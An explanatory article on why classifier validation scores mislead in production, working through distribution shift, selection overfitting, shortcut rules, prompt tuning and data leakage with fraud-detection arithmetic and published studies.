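# Why classifiers that score well in validation fail in production: skewed validation data, repeated tuning and shortcut rules

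## What a validation score measures and the two ways it misleads

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as card payments into fraudulent and genuine, chest X-rays into pneumonia and no pneumonia, or software into malicious and harmless. Its developers collect past cases for which somebody has already recorded the right answer (the label), and a learning algorithm fits a sorting rule to those cases. Before the classifier goes into production, meaning live use on new inputs, the developers test it on labelled cases that the algorithm did not use. The result is the validation score, which people read as a forecast of live performance. The forecast can fail for two reasons, and fixing one does not fix the other. The team may have tried so many versions that the best score was partly due to luck, or live inputs may differ from the validation data.

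### Three sets of data and one assumption

Teams usually divide their labelled cases into training, validation and test sets. They fit each candidate model to the training set, then compare the models' scores on the validation set to choose one. They also use the validation set to settle design choices, such as the depth of a decision tree or the threshold for raising an alarm. They use the test set only once, after these choices are final, to estimate how the chosen model will perform.

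Writers swap the terms "validation set" and "test set" often enough to cause confusion. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) uses them interchangeably for ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, because most researchers had developed their models on its official validation set. Whatever a set is called, once a team has used its cases to choose a model, those cases no longer give a clean test of that model.

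All of this assumes that the cases in the three sets and the live inputs are drawn independently from one probability distribution. For a case with features x and label y, the model's answer is f(x). We want to know the probability that f(x) ≠ y over the whole distribution, but we can measure only the share of wrong answers in a finite sample. Recht and colleagues observe that using this share as a proxy for the probability "underlies essentially all empirical evaluations in machine learning".

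Card fraud is a poor fit for the assumption that production data will follow the same distribution as validation data. Lucas and Jurgovsky (2020) point out in *Credit card fraud detection using machine learning* that fraudsters change their tactics as old ones stop working, and that cardholders shop differently from season to season. According to *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 theory text on deep learning, low error on one distribution implies low error on another only if there is some known relation between the data already seen and the data to come.

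### What the common scores count

Take 10,000 payments, of which 100 are fraudulent, and a classifier that flags 200 of them, 80 correctly.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 80 (true positives) | 20 (false negatives) | 100 |
| Genuine | 120 (false positives) | 9,780 (true negatives) | 9,900 |

- Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right: (80 + 9,780) / 10,000 = 98.6%.
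- Precision, the share of flagged payments that are fraudulent: 80 / 200 = 40%.
- Recall, the share of frauds that the classifier flags: 80 / 100 = 80%.
- False positive rate, the share of genuine payments that it flags: 120 / 9,900 = 1.2%.
- F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall: 2 × 0.4 × 0.8 / (0.4 + 0.8) = 0.53.

A program that flags nothing gets 9,900 of these 10,000 payments right. Its accuracy is 99%, higher than that of the classifier that stops four in five frauds, because when only 1% of cases are positive, accuracy mostly measures how many easy negatives are classified correctly.

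The Fraud Detection Handbook, an online textbook, makes the same point in *Threshold-based metrics* with an example of ten payments, two of them fraudulent. A model gives each payment a score between 0 and 1, and the operator flags every payment that scores above a threshold. A threshold of 1 flags nothing, while a threshold of 0.3 catches both frauds but raises two false alarms. Accuracy is 80% in both cases because it counts a missed fraud and a false alarm as equal errors, although hardly any bank considers them equally serious.

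Every threshold produces its own table, but the AUC doesn't depend on a single threshold. It is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots recall against the false positive rate at all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen fraud gets a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine payment. In the ten-payment example, the frauds score 0.9 and 0.35. The first outranks all eight genuine payments and the second outranks six, so the model orders 14 of the 16 possible pairs correctly and its AUC is 0.875. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5 on average.

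AUC is less useful in fraud work because most of the curve describes thresholds nobody could use. Investigators can check perhaps one payment in a thousand, according to the Fraud Detection Handbook's *Threshold-free metrics*, so any false positive rate above 0.1% is too high. Average precision, which summarises precision across all levels of recall, puts more weight on the usable thresholds. The choice between the two scores can change which model is picked. On the handbook's simulated payments, a decision tree of unlimited depth beats a tree of depth two on AUC, 0.788 to 0.763, but loses on average precision, 0.309 to 0.496.

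### Three ways for production to differ

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained or evaluated on and the data it is later used on. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) lists six other terms for the same idea and proposes definitions that most later work follows. Let p stand for probabilities in the validation data and q for probabilities in production.

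Under **covariate shift**, the mix of inputs changes (q(x) ≠ p(x)), but a payment with given features is as likely to be fraudulent as before (q(y|x) = p(y|x)). Holiday shopping is the standard example in fraud detection, assuming fraudsters don't change their behavior.

Lucas, Portier and colleagues (2019), in *Dataset shift quantification for credit card fraud detection*, measured how large such changes are in Belgian in-shop card payments from March to May 2015. For each pair of the 92 days, they trained a classifier on 20,000 payments from each day to tell which day a payment came from. The more accurate the classifier was, the more the two days differed. The days fell into four groups: working days, Saturdays together with most Fridays, Sundays together with public holidays, and weekdays in the school holidays. A validation set from ordinary weeks in March would contain no days like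 the school holidays in April. The method compares only inputs, so it cannot show whether q(y|x) stayed the same.

**Label shift** means that q(y) ≠ p(y) while q(x|y) = p(x|y). Fraud becomes more or less common, but fraudulent and genuine payments each look the same as before. This could happen when thieves get hold of a wave of stolen card numbers and use them in the familiar way.

*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) proves that under label shift a fixed classifier flags the same share of each class, because its output depends on the label only through the features. Recall, the false positive rate and AUC therefore carry over to production, but precision does not. Suppose the classifier in the table moves to a market where 0.1% of payments are fraudulent. Among 10,000 payments, it catches 8 of 10 frauds and raises about 121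 false alarms, so its precision falls from 40% to 6%. On a validation set with equal numbers of fraudulent and legitimate payments, the same classifier would have shown a precision of 98.5%.

The same calculation can be reversed to get the fraud rate from the share of payments flagged. If the classifier starts flagging 3% of payments instead of 2%, and label shift is the only change, the new fraud rate must be (3% − 1.2%) / (80% − 1.2%), or about 2.3%. Lipton and colleagues build their estimator on this step, which needs no labels from production. If fraudsters have also changed their methods, the figure is wrong.

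Lucas and Jurgovsky give a formula for label shift that mistakenly holds p(y|x) fixed. If p(y|x) stays fixed and the fraud rate changes, the mix of inputs must have changed, which is covariate shift. Under label shift, p(y|x) normally changes. For example, a cough is stronger evidence of pneumonia during an epidemic than in August.

**Concept shift** occurs when q(y|x) ≠ p(y|x) while q(x) = p(x), so the same features now imply different label probabilities. For example, if fraudsters switch from large purchases at night to small ones in the afternoon, a small afternoon payment becomes riskier than it was. Fraud researchers write about this kind of shift more than any other, and usually call it "concept drift".

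Real changes rarely fit neatly into these categories. Moreno-Torres and colleagues tie covariate shift to problems in which the features cause the label, and label shift to problems in which the label causes the features. They place card fraud in the first group, which is debatable because the theft of a card causes the odd purchases. They also set aside cases in which q(x) and q(y|x) both change as too hard to solve. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) later addresses some of these cases by analysing a family of shifts that combine covariate and label shift. It notes that critics have found either assumption alone insufficient for common tasks.

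### Splitting the gap in two

Suppose a team reports a validation error and production turns out worse. Between the two figures lies a third that hardly anyone measures, the error that the chosen model would make on fresh cases from the same source as the validation set. Adding and subtracting it gives

production error − reported error = (fresh error − reported error) + (production error − fresh error).

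The expression in the first pair of brackets is the *selection term*. If the team fixed the model in advance, this term is sampling noise, as likely to make the model look better as worse. But if the team tries fifty versions and keeps the one with the lowest reported error, it selects partly for luck, and the chosen version's reported error will tend to be too low. That shortfall is selection overfitting. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018) distinguishes it from the more familiar overfitting, in which a model memorises its training set, and argues that fitting to the test set is the more important of the two. Looking at a score, changing the model and looking again is enough to cause it, even if no one cheats. This is routine in machine learning competitions, which Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) calls a "perfect example" of the problem.

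More validation data shrinks the selection term because chance errors average out. Recht and colleagues calculate that with 10,000 test images, chance moves the accuracy of an independent model by at most about one percentage point either way, at 95% confidence. A fraud classifier's recall, however, is measured only on the frauds. The table above has 100 of them, so the matching margin is about eight points.

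The remaining difference, production error minus fresh error, is the *shift term*. More data of the same kind does not reduce it. A million extra payments from March would make the estimate of the March error very precise but would not change the April error. The shift term can also be negative, if production data is easier to classify.

This decomposition comes from Recht and colleagues, who built new test sets for two image benchmarks by repeating the original collection procedure as closely as they could. They split the change in error into an "adaptivity gap", a "distribution gap" and the sampling error of the new set. Sampling error drops out here because production error means the long-run rate. Accuracy on ImageNet fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. They attributed most of the drop to the distribution gap because later, heavily tuned models lost less accuracy than earlier ones, whereas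 overfitting to the old test set would have made them lose more. Their careful replication had still produced a different data distribution. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020) later traced part of the drop to a difference in how the two image sets had been selected.

*When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tests classifiers that screen the text users send to a language model for malicious instructions. One classifier reached an AUC of 0.996 in cross-validation, where each fifth of the data serves once as the validation set. It reached 0.997 on held-out test sets from the same sources, so the selection term was about zero. The researchers then left each source dataset out of training and tested on it, and the AUC fell to 0.912. Nearly all of the gap is therefore in the shift term, although some of it may reflect the smaller training set, and an unseen dataset is only a stand-in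 for production. A team that followed the standard advice to use its test set only once would still have missed this drop if the test set came from the same sources as the training data.

The two-way split is exact because it is plain algebra, and it holds for precision or AUC as well as for error. The size of the shift term depends on which score is used. In the move to the market with 0.1% fraud, it is zero for recall and 34 points for precision. Finer splits are less exact. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) divides the gap between benchmark and deployment among the benchmark's assumptions, and warns that the shares depend on the order in which one relaxes them. It is therefore more reasonable to ask how much of a gap comes from shift overall than to expect a clean percentage for each kind of shift.

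### Shortcuts, and which check goes with which term

A shortcut is a feature or rule that predicts the label in the available data but not elsewhere. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes shortcuts as rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail in harder conditions, including real use.

Shortcut rules are also called spurious correlations or the Clever Hans effect, and *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) treats these as names for one problem. For example, flagging every purchase in one merchant category would be a shortcut if that category happened to contain most of the recorded fraud. The rule would work just as well on fresh data from the same source. Performance would drop only when the link between category and fraud weakened, so the loss would appear in the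 shift term.

Each check on a reported score therefore addresses one term more than the other. An unused test set and a count of the versions the team tried address the selection term. Tests on sources, sites and periods the model has never seen address the shift term. Finding out which rule the model uses also addresses the shift term, and can expose a shortcut before deployment. So does checking the labels, because the reported error counts disagreements with the recorded labels, while losses in production depend on what was really fraud.

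Leakage is information in the training or evaluation data that a live prediction would not have. Most leakage is also a form of shift, because the validation inputs contain something that production inputs lack. The exception is copies of training cases in the validation set. These make the reported error lower than the fresh error, which inflates the selection term even if the team trained only one model.

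## How a skewed validation set makes a category rule win

If a validation set contains far more fraud in one kind of payment than production will, a crude rule about that kind of payment can outscore a model that has learned how thieves behave. The example below is invented and uses round numbers to make the arithmetic easy to follow.

### An invented example: gift cards

A bank has 10,000 labelled payments for validation and will later process 100,000 in production.

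| | Payments | Fraudulent | Genuine | Fraud rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation, gift cards | 1,000 | 800 | 200 | 80% |
| Validation, everything else | 9,000 | 200 | 8,800 | 2.2% |
| Production, gift cards | 5,000 | 100 | 4,900 | 2% |
| Production, everything else | 95,000 | 900 | 94,100 | 0.95% |

Rule B flags every gift card payment and nothing else. Model A ignores the merchant category and uses behaviour, such as a sudden run of purchases from an unfamiliar device. It catches 70% of fraud and flags 2% of genuine payments, and both rates are the same in every category.

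| | B, validation | A, validation | B, production | A, production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 96.0% | 95.2% | 94.2% | 97.7% |
| Precision | 80.0% | 79.5% | 2.0% | 26.1% |
| Recall | 80% | 70% | 10% | 70% |

B scores higher in all three validation comparisons, and also on F1 (0.80 to 0.74) and AUC (0.89 to 0.84). A team that chooses by validation scores will choose B.

In production, B raises 5,000 alarms, 4,900 of them false, and misses 900 of the 1,000 frauds. A would have caught 700 frauds with 1,980 false alarms. B's accuracy has dropped by less than two points, so a team that watches only accuracy might not notice the problem for some time.

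### Rarer fraud and a broken rule

A's precision drops by 53 points solely because fraud is rarer in production. The odds that a flagged payment is fraudulent equal the odds of fraud in the data multiplied by recall and divided by the false positive rate. A's recall is 70% and its false positive rate is 2% in both settings, so the odds of fraud are multiplied by 70 / 2 = 35. In validation, the odds of fraud are 1 to 9, which gives 35 to 9, a precision of 79.5%. In production, they are 1 to 99, which gives 35 to 99, a precision of 26.1%.

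B's ratio in validation is almost the same as A's, 80% / 2.2% = 36, but in production it falls to 10% / 4.9%, or about 2. The odds that one of B's alarms is right fall from 4:1 to 1:49, a factor of 196. Rarer fraud accounts for a factor of 11, as it does for A. The remaining factor of about 18 comes from the broken link between gift cards and fraud.

If the only change had been that fraud became rarer, B would have kept its recall of 80% and had a precision of 26.7%, both still slightly higher than A's. A's accuracy would have been a tenth of a point higher than B's. The bank would have been disappointed with B's precision but would have had little reason to regret choosing it.

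The change in category mix affects A this little because its two rates are the same in every category. A real behavioural model would catch a larger share of fraud in some categories than in others, so its recall would change with the mix.

Warning signs designed for the first kind of loss can mislead about the second. *GeNeX* (2026), which proposes a method against overfitting to validation data, derives a bound on production risk that grows with the change in class mix. The derivation assumes label shift, an assumption that is harmless for A but wrong for B. *GeNeX* also uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence between a model's outputs on the two datasets, which can be computed without production labels, and treats a high value as a sign that the validation score is unreliable. In the gift card example, the share of payments flagged falls from 8.8% to 2.7% for A and from 10% to 5% for B. The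 divergence between those yes/no outputs is about twice as large for A, so it would give a stronger warning about the better model.

### How sampling creates the link

The validation set above could be built entirely from real, correctly labeled payments. A stream of 800,000 payments with the same make-up as production would contain 800 gift card frauds, 7,200 other frauds, 39,200 genuine gift card payments and 752,800 other genuine payments. If investigators have just finished with a gift card scam, their files might hold all 800 gift card frauds but only 200 of the other frauds. If the team then adds 200 of the genuine gift card payments and 8,800 of the other genuine payments, the counts match the validation table exactly.

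The validation set was misleading because a payment's chance of entering it depended on the combination of its category and label. Sampling by label alone distorts the results less. *SR-Fraud* (Tan, Ma and Zhang, 2026), a study of production payments at the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, kept all the confirmed fraud and only a sample of the legitimate traffic. Fraud makes up 5.04% of its 16,140 payments, which is not the production rate, so precision changes, as under label shift, but recall does not. Sampling legitimate payments at the same rate in every category also preserves the relation between category and fraud. In the invented production data, the odds of fraud are 2.1 times as high for gift cards as for other payments, and this ratio would stay the same after such sampling, but in the validation set it is 176.

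*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes how researchers deliberately created a link of this kind in a set of restaurant reviews. They kept only the positive reviews that mentioned ambiance and the negative ones that didn't, without altering any of them. A model trained on the remaining 4,038 reviews learned to predict a positive opinion whenever a review mentioned ambiance.

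The link can also be real but temporary. If the scam was active during the validation weeks, even a fair sample of those weeks would show the same pattern, and the rule would fail once the scam ended.

### Why training settles on the category

Suppose the training data came from the same files. A program that flags nothing has a 10% error rate. A rule that checks only whether the merchant sells gift cards reduces that to 4%. A's behavioural features require a history for each customer and several conditions, but reduce it only to 4.8%. An algorithm that minimises training error would therefore favour the gift-card rule.

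In 2020 Geirhos and colleagues compared shortcut learning to a principle of least effort. Harshay Shah and colleagues trained networks on artificial data in which several features predicted the label, and found that the networks could rely on the simplest one and ignore the rest (*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, 2020).

*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) formally defines a shortcut as a rule that gives the right answer on every training case but has a shorter description than the rule the designers intended. A short rule that fits the training data normally comes with a good guarantee of accuracy on new data from the same distribution. That guarantee no longer holds when the distribution changes, and the shortest rule that fits may work only in the training domain.

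Giving the algorithm both the category and A's behavioural signal may not fix this. The next table shows how many payments in each group are fraudulent.

| | Flagged by A | Not flagged by A |
|---|---|---|
| Validation, gift cards | 560 of 564 (99%) | 240 of 436 (55%) |
| Validation, everything else | 140 of 316 (44%) | 60 of 8,684 (0.7%) |
| Production, gift cards | 70 of 168 (42%) | 30 of 4,832 (0.6%) |
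| Production, everything else | 630 of 2,512 (25%) | 270 of 92,488 (0.3%) |

A classifier is most accurate when it flags every group that is more than half fraudulent and no others. In the validation data, those are the two gift card groups, so the most accurate classifier is again rule B. It ignores the behavioural signal, even though that signal is available and useful.

A bank that worries more about missed fraud might flag a payment that meets either condition. This rule catches 94% of fraud with 71% precision in validation, but only 73% with 10% precision in production. Adding the category condition to A catches 30 more frauds but raises 4,802 more false alarms. Shortcuts in real models are probably more often mixed with useful conditions, as here, and harder to spot because part of the model still works.

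### Why the validation data cannot reject the rule

B would again get about 96% right on new payments from the same files, so its score of 96% is a sound estimate for that data. The selection term from the previous section is close to zero, and the whole problem comes from the shift term.

Testing for significance and labeling more payments of the same kind would both make the team more confident in the wrong classifier, B. A and B disagree on 752 of the 10,000 validation payments, and B is right on 416 of them and A on 336. If the two were equally good, chance would produce a gap that wide less than 1% of the time, so the difference is statistically significant. Labeling ten times as many payments would cost more money and widen the gap to more than nine standard errors.

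Models that tie in validation can also perform very differently in production. If A caught 78% of fraud instead of 70%, both models would score 96.0% in validation, but in production A would have a precision of 28% and a recall of 78%, against B's 2% and 10%. Alexander D'Amour and colleagues called this problem underspecification in 2020. A training procedure is underspecified when it can produce many models with equally good held-out scores that behave differently in use. They found that changing only the random seed at the start of training could produce such differences.

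Language models trained as classifiers show the same ambiguity. *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?* (2026) describes a model trained on cyber-harm data with the question "Is this a cyber attack?" It began to flag chemical harms and misinformation as well. When all the harmful examples in training are about cyber attacks, "harmful" and "harmful in the cyber sense" are easily confused. In another test, a model trained to detect harm was asked whether the user was French. It kept answering yes to the kinds of harm it had seen in training, although it had answered the question correctly before that training. Clear wording did not prevent either failure, because the model had inferred its task from the data. Further training on following instructions largely corrected the first failure and reduced the second.

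### Defining a shortcut by conditional independence

A shortcut is more than a feature that correlates with the label, since good features do that too. Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, give a definition that separates the two. Split each input into a core part c and a spurious part s, and again let p stand for probabilities in the available data and q for probabilities in production. The part s is spurious if

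p(y | c, s) ≠ p(y | c) and q(y | c, s) = q(y | c).

During training, but not in deployment, s carries information about the label that c lacks. Shortcut learning means that the model relies on s.

For gift cards, let c be A's flag and s the merchant category. Among the validation payments that A flags, 99% of gift card purchases and 44% of other payments are fraudulent, so the category adds a lot of information beyond the flag. In production the figures are 42% and 25%. A much smaller gap remains, so the example meets the second condition only approximately. To meet it exactly, gift cards and other payments would need the same fraud rate. Most real shortcuts will also meet it only approximately, because merchants, hospitals and websites differ somewhat in their true rates.

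Tanaka and colleagues built an experiment in which the way the algorithms work guarantees that a feature is irrelevant. Their models predict which of two optimisation algorithms will better find the lowest point of a given mathematical function, using statistics that describe the function's landscape. Some optimisation algorithms only compare which of two values is lower, so stretching the scale of the values unevenly doesn't affect them as long as the order stays the same. The stretching does change the landscape statistics, so it will reveal a model that uses them as a shortcut.

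The researchers measured performance by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average. A model using all 59 landscape statistics scored 0.85 on ordinary test problems and 0.23 on stretched ones, although the right answers were identical. A model using only statistics that stretching cannot affect scored 0.45 on both. When the researchers computed the statistics from the ranks of the values instead, the score was 0.66 on both.

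A team choosing by the ordinary test would pick the model that scored 0.85 over the one that scored 0.66. On stretched problems, the model it picked would score only 0.23, while the other would still score 0.66. Computing the statistics from ranks came last on the ordinary test for every set of algorithms in the study. These are regression models and the stretching is artificial, so the results don't show how often shortcuts arise in practice. They do show a measured reversal like the one in the gift card example, and the task itself did not change.

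### When shift changes the order of the models

When choosing a model, whether the candidates keep their order matters more than how far their scores drop. If a shift takes ten points off every candidate, the best one is still on top. Nagarsekar, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *A Generalisation Signal Need Not Be a Model-Selection Signal*, measured how well this order holds, which they called rank transfer. For each comparison, they trained 48 neural networks with different widths, depths, learning rates and amounts of regularisation. They then ranked the networks by validation loss and by loss on the deployment data, and computed the Spearman correlation between the rankings, which is 1 if the order is the same, 0 if the rankings are unrelated and −1 if the order is reversed.

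| Prediction task | Rank transfer |
|---|---|
| Properties of molecules, five conditions | 0.44 to 0.77 |
| Response to drugs absent from training | 0.19 |
| Protein fitness, Amylase | 0.01 |
| Protein fitness, Hydrophobic Core | −0.10 |

The molecular conditions include tests on molecules with unfamiliar core structures and one deliberately constructed mismatch. Even under that mismatch, the correlation was 0.72, so a difference between validation and production data doesn't prove that the choice of model was bad.

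Validation failed in the Hydrophobic Core task because its data came from the same fitness range as the training data. The networks trained on protein variants of below-median fitness, and every deployment variant was fitter than all of them. Validation scores therefore could not measure how well a network extrapolated. The network that did best in deployment was typically four times as wide as the one chosen by validation, with twice the learning rate and less regularisation. The chosen network's ranking of the deployment variants had a correlation of 0.320 with their true fitness, compared with 0.312 for a network picked at random.

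Amylase is weaker evidence because in 18 of 20 repetitions, no network beat predicting the training average for every protein, so there was hardly a good model to choose. The rank transfer of 0.01 also excludes networks that collapsed during training and gave nearly constant output. With those included, it was −0.75, because they did badly in validation and comparatively well in deployment.

Nagarsekar and colleagues tested whether measurements of the trained network itself, such as how sharply its loss curves around the solution, could replace validation where it fails. They found no consistent gain. On Hydrophobic Core, where help was most needed, adding their main measure to the validation score made the choice of network significantly worse.

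Their tasks are all regression, but classifier rankings also change between datasets. *To Jev or Not?* (2026) compares models that detect hate speech and finds that none is best on every dataset. One model, CoPE, ties with another, Jev, on one dataset and reaches an F1 of 0.936 on a second, but falls behind the leaders on two more. The paper concludes that the ranking on one dataset is a poor predictor of the ranking on the next.

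Whether the validation ranking holds in production also depends on the metric. If the gift card example included a program that flags nothing, the order by accuracy would be B, A and then that program in validation, and the reverse in production. By recall, A and B would also swap places, but the program that flags nothing would be last in both.

### Category rules written into prompts

Many classifiers are now language models that receive written instructions, called a prompt, along with the case to classify. Teams often tune the prompt automatically: an optimiser, usually another language model, uses the classifier's mistakes on labelled examples to rewrite the prompt, and the team keeps the version that scores best. A category rule can then appear in the prompt as a plain sentence, such as "treat gift card purchases as fraud", which makes it easier to find than a rule encoded in a network's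 weights.

Some optimisers are instructed to add such rules. The optimiser in *Simplicity is Enough* (2026) is told to add "category-specific strategies", with an example from geometry, on the theory that more specific strategies generalise better. Its instructions also forbid copying test cases or their answers into the prompt, but the gift card sentence would still be allowed because it doesn't copy a case.

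Cui, Xue and colleagues (2026) describe in *From Errors to Rules* how their optimiser wrote a rule of this form. It worked on TREC, a dataset of questions sorted into six types. One type, "human beings", oddly includes questions about companies, schools and other organisations. The classifier had put a question about a Japanese electronics company under "entities". From that one mistake the optimiser wrote a rule that questions about a company, organisation, band or team go under "human beings", which corrected the classifier's answers to more than 25 test questions. The tuned prompt scored 90.0% on the test set, the best result of the six methods compared.

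The rule is right for TREC, but the test questions follow the same convention as the training questions, so a high test score cannot show whether the rule would suit anyone else's questions. It would be useless to a help desk that wanted to separate questions about people from questions about firms. Cui and colleagues make the same point about another of their tuned prompts, for hate speech. Its rules reflect one dataset's annotation criterion and might need replacing for a dataset with different guidelines.

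Tuned prompts also overfit the examples used to select them. Cui and colleagues found that DSPy, a widely used optimiser, compared prompts on batches of 35 examples, where scores were up to 14 points higher than test accuracy. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) followed 17 tuned prompts and found an average gain of 7.9 points on the validation examples but 5.2 on test examples, about a third less.

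In *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025), Madras, Safyan and Zhang tuned a prompt to detect hate speech, but this barely improved its accuracy on new examples. The tuned prompt had an error of 8.7% on the tuning examples and 14.1% on the test set, compared with a test error of 14.5% for the handwritten prompt "Does this input contain hate speech?" Tuning had produced a long definition that required prejudice against a specific group and an intent to cause harm. When the researchers penalised prompts that a language model would find improbable, the best result was close to the handwritten question and had a test error of 10.4%. The test comments came from the same dataset as the tuning examples, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect of distribution shift.

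*Robust Prompt Optimization for Large Language Models Against Distribution Shifts* (2023) noted that existing methods ignored differences between training and test data. Whether tuned prompts still work when the data changes has been an open question since at least then. Li (2025), in *DRO-InstructZero*, attributes their failures to optimising average performance on a single evaluation distribution, and instead searches for prompts that perform well in the worst case among similar distributions.

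The most detailed measurements come from Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *TextReg*. They describe prompts that grow longer during tuning as the optimiser adds narrow patches. Their example, for a counting task, is an instruction to count tomatoes as vegetables whenever the input mentions them. They tuned prompts on logic puzzles and arithmetic problems and tested them on harder or different ones. On all six tests with the small model Phi-3.5, prompts from one optimiser, REVOLVE, scored between 1.4 and 13.6 points lower than a simple request to reason step by step.

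That result is the worst in the study. With another model, Llama 3.1, REVOLVE's prompts beat the simple one by 17 points on two of the tests. The researchers also tuned every prompt on a different language model from the ones they tested, so some of the loss may come from the change of model. The study makes it plausible that narrow rules do harm after a shift, but it tested reasoning puzzles rather than classification, so it doesn't show how much harm a category rule would do.

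A prompt can score well without being about the task. *Spurious Prompts* (2026) searches for instructions that avoid the task's vocabulary and give no hint of how to solve it. Across several models and benchmarks, the prompts it found matched or beat prompts written for the task. This is another form of underspecification, because a prompt that explains the task and one that happens to work can get the same benchmark score.

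A search found no measured case of the full chain, in which tuning on skewed validation data writes a category rule into a prompt and the rule then fails in production. The closest is a baseline in the Coinbase study. Once a week, a language model reviewed past payments, including frauds it had missed, and rewrote a free-text document of lessons that went into its prompt without being checked against the data. Tan and colleagues tried this with three language models, which blocked between 5% and 9% of payments without the document and 15%, 32% and 41% with it. With the document, the models caught far more fraud than CatBoost, a conventional decision-tree model set to block 5%, but their precision was 13 to 25 points lower. At a block rate of 41%, precision could not have exceeded 12% on this benchmark even if the model had caught every fraud.

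Tan and colleagues attribute the result to "overly broad or aggressive patterns" in the document. They don't print the lessons, so it's unclear whether these singled out categories. They deliberately left the baseline without checks to isolate the effect of checking. In their own system, a language model also proposes rules, but a separate program admits a rule only if past payments with confirmed outcomes support it. With the same three language models, that system blocked between 4.6% and 6.4% of payments.

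## Checking the split: leakage and time order in fraud data

In the gift card example, the validation data were skewed. A score can also mislead because the validation data are not really separate from the training data. Roy (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy*, cites a survey by Kapoor and Narayanan that documented leakage in 294 papers across 17 fields. An auditor can look for most kinds of leakage without retraining the model, by asking how the team divided the data and what it did to them beforehand:

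1. Do the same rows, or near-copies of them, appear in both the training and the evaluation data?
2. Did the team scale features, select them or create artificial cases before it split the data?
3. Do the same cards, customers or accounts appear on both sides?
4. Does any feature contain information recorded after the moment of prediction?
5. Do the evaluation cases come later in time than the training cases?
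6. Is fraud as rare in the evaluation data as in production?

### Copies of the same row

The easiest check is to search for rows that match on every feature. Roy did this for a public IBM dataset of 7,043 telephone customers, used to predict which customers will cancel (churn). Only 22 rows were exact duplicates, too few to matter much. But 18 combinations of feature values appeared both among customers who cancelled and among customers who stayed. A model that uses only those features must misclassify at least 18 customers, so its accuracy over the whole dataset cannot exceed 99.74%. The most cited study of this dataset reports 99.01%, which is suspiciously close to that limit, although Roy did not rerun the study.

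Keeping all copies of a duplicated payment on one side of the split is enough. Deleting the extra copies can be wrong, because a customer may really make the same payment twice.

Splitting the data twice can also put the same payment in both the training and test data. This probably happened in one experiment on the European card dataset, the most widely used public dataset on card fraud, which holds 284,807 payments made over two days in September 2013. Of these, 492 (0.17%) were fraudulent. Popova and Gardi (2025), in *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, combined all 492 frauds with 492 genuine payments and trained models on three quarters of this sample. They then tested the models on a quarter of the full dataset, including 123 frauds. If they drew the two splits independently, about 90 of those 123 frauds were also in the training data. The best recall in that test, 96%, is therefore weak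 evidence of how well the models detect new fraud.

### Artificial frauds made before the split

Anything a team computes from the data, such as the average it uses to scale a feature, should come from the training set alone. The harm from a mistake depends on the step. In *When Graph Structure Becomes a Liability* (2026), Maganti recomputed the scaling from training data only and found that a random forest's F1 changed by 0.003. But a random forest combines the votes of many decision trees, which only compare features with cut-offs, so rescaling hardly affects it. The result is therefore weak evidence about neural networks, which are more sensitive to scaling.

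SMOTE (synthetic minority over-sampling technique) can do far more damage. It balances the two classes by inventing frauds. For a real fraud x_i, it picks one of the most similar other frauds, x_k, and a random number δ between 0 and 1, and adds the case

x_new = x_i + δ(x_k − x_i).

The new case lies on the straight line between the two real ones. If the first fraud was for €100 and the second for €120, then δ = 0.25 gives a fraud for €105, and every other feature also moves a quarter of the way.

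To balance the European card dataset, SMOTE must create 283,823 synthetic frauds, or 577 for each real one. With the common setting of five nearest neighbors, about 115 of these lie on the line between a real fraud and each of its neighbors. A random split after this step puts some of them in the training set and others in the test set. A flexible model can then score well by memorizing where the training frauds are, because the test frauds lie between them.

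Hayat and Magnier (2025), in *Data Leakage and Deceptive Performance*, deliberately made the mistake of applying SMOTE to the whole dataset before splitting it. They then trained a neural network with one hidden layer of 16 neurons, which reached 99.9% recall and 99.2% precision. More than 99.8% of the frauds in the balanced data were artificial, so almost all the frauds in the test set were too. They also reviewed 20 published methods for detecting card fraud and found or suspected balancing before the split in about half of them.

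Their experiment shows that a flawed procedure can produce an excellent score, but not how much of the score came from the flaw, because they did not run a correct version for comparison. The network still reached 94% recall and 98% precision with no hidden layer. A model that simple can hardly memorise hundreds of thousands of points, so leakage is unlikely to be the main reason for its score. Most frauds in this dataset are probably easy to tell apart from genuine payments, at least when the test set is balanced.

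Popova and Gardi split the data before using SMOTE, and their neural network had 85% recall on a balanced test set. That is about 15 points below Hayat and Magnier's figure, but the comparison is rough because the two networks also differ in size and training.

Roy ran a controlled comparison on the telephone data, with ten types of classifier and 15 random seeds. Using SMOTE before the split instead of after it raised F1 by 13.1 points. About 36% of the artificial training cases were interpolations of customers in the test set. Class weighting, which makes errors on the rarer class count for more during training but creates no new cases, did not inflate the score when Roy applied it before the split. The contrast was almost the same size on data from an Iranian telephone company.

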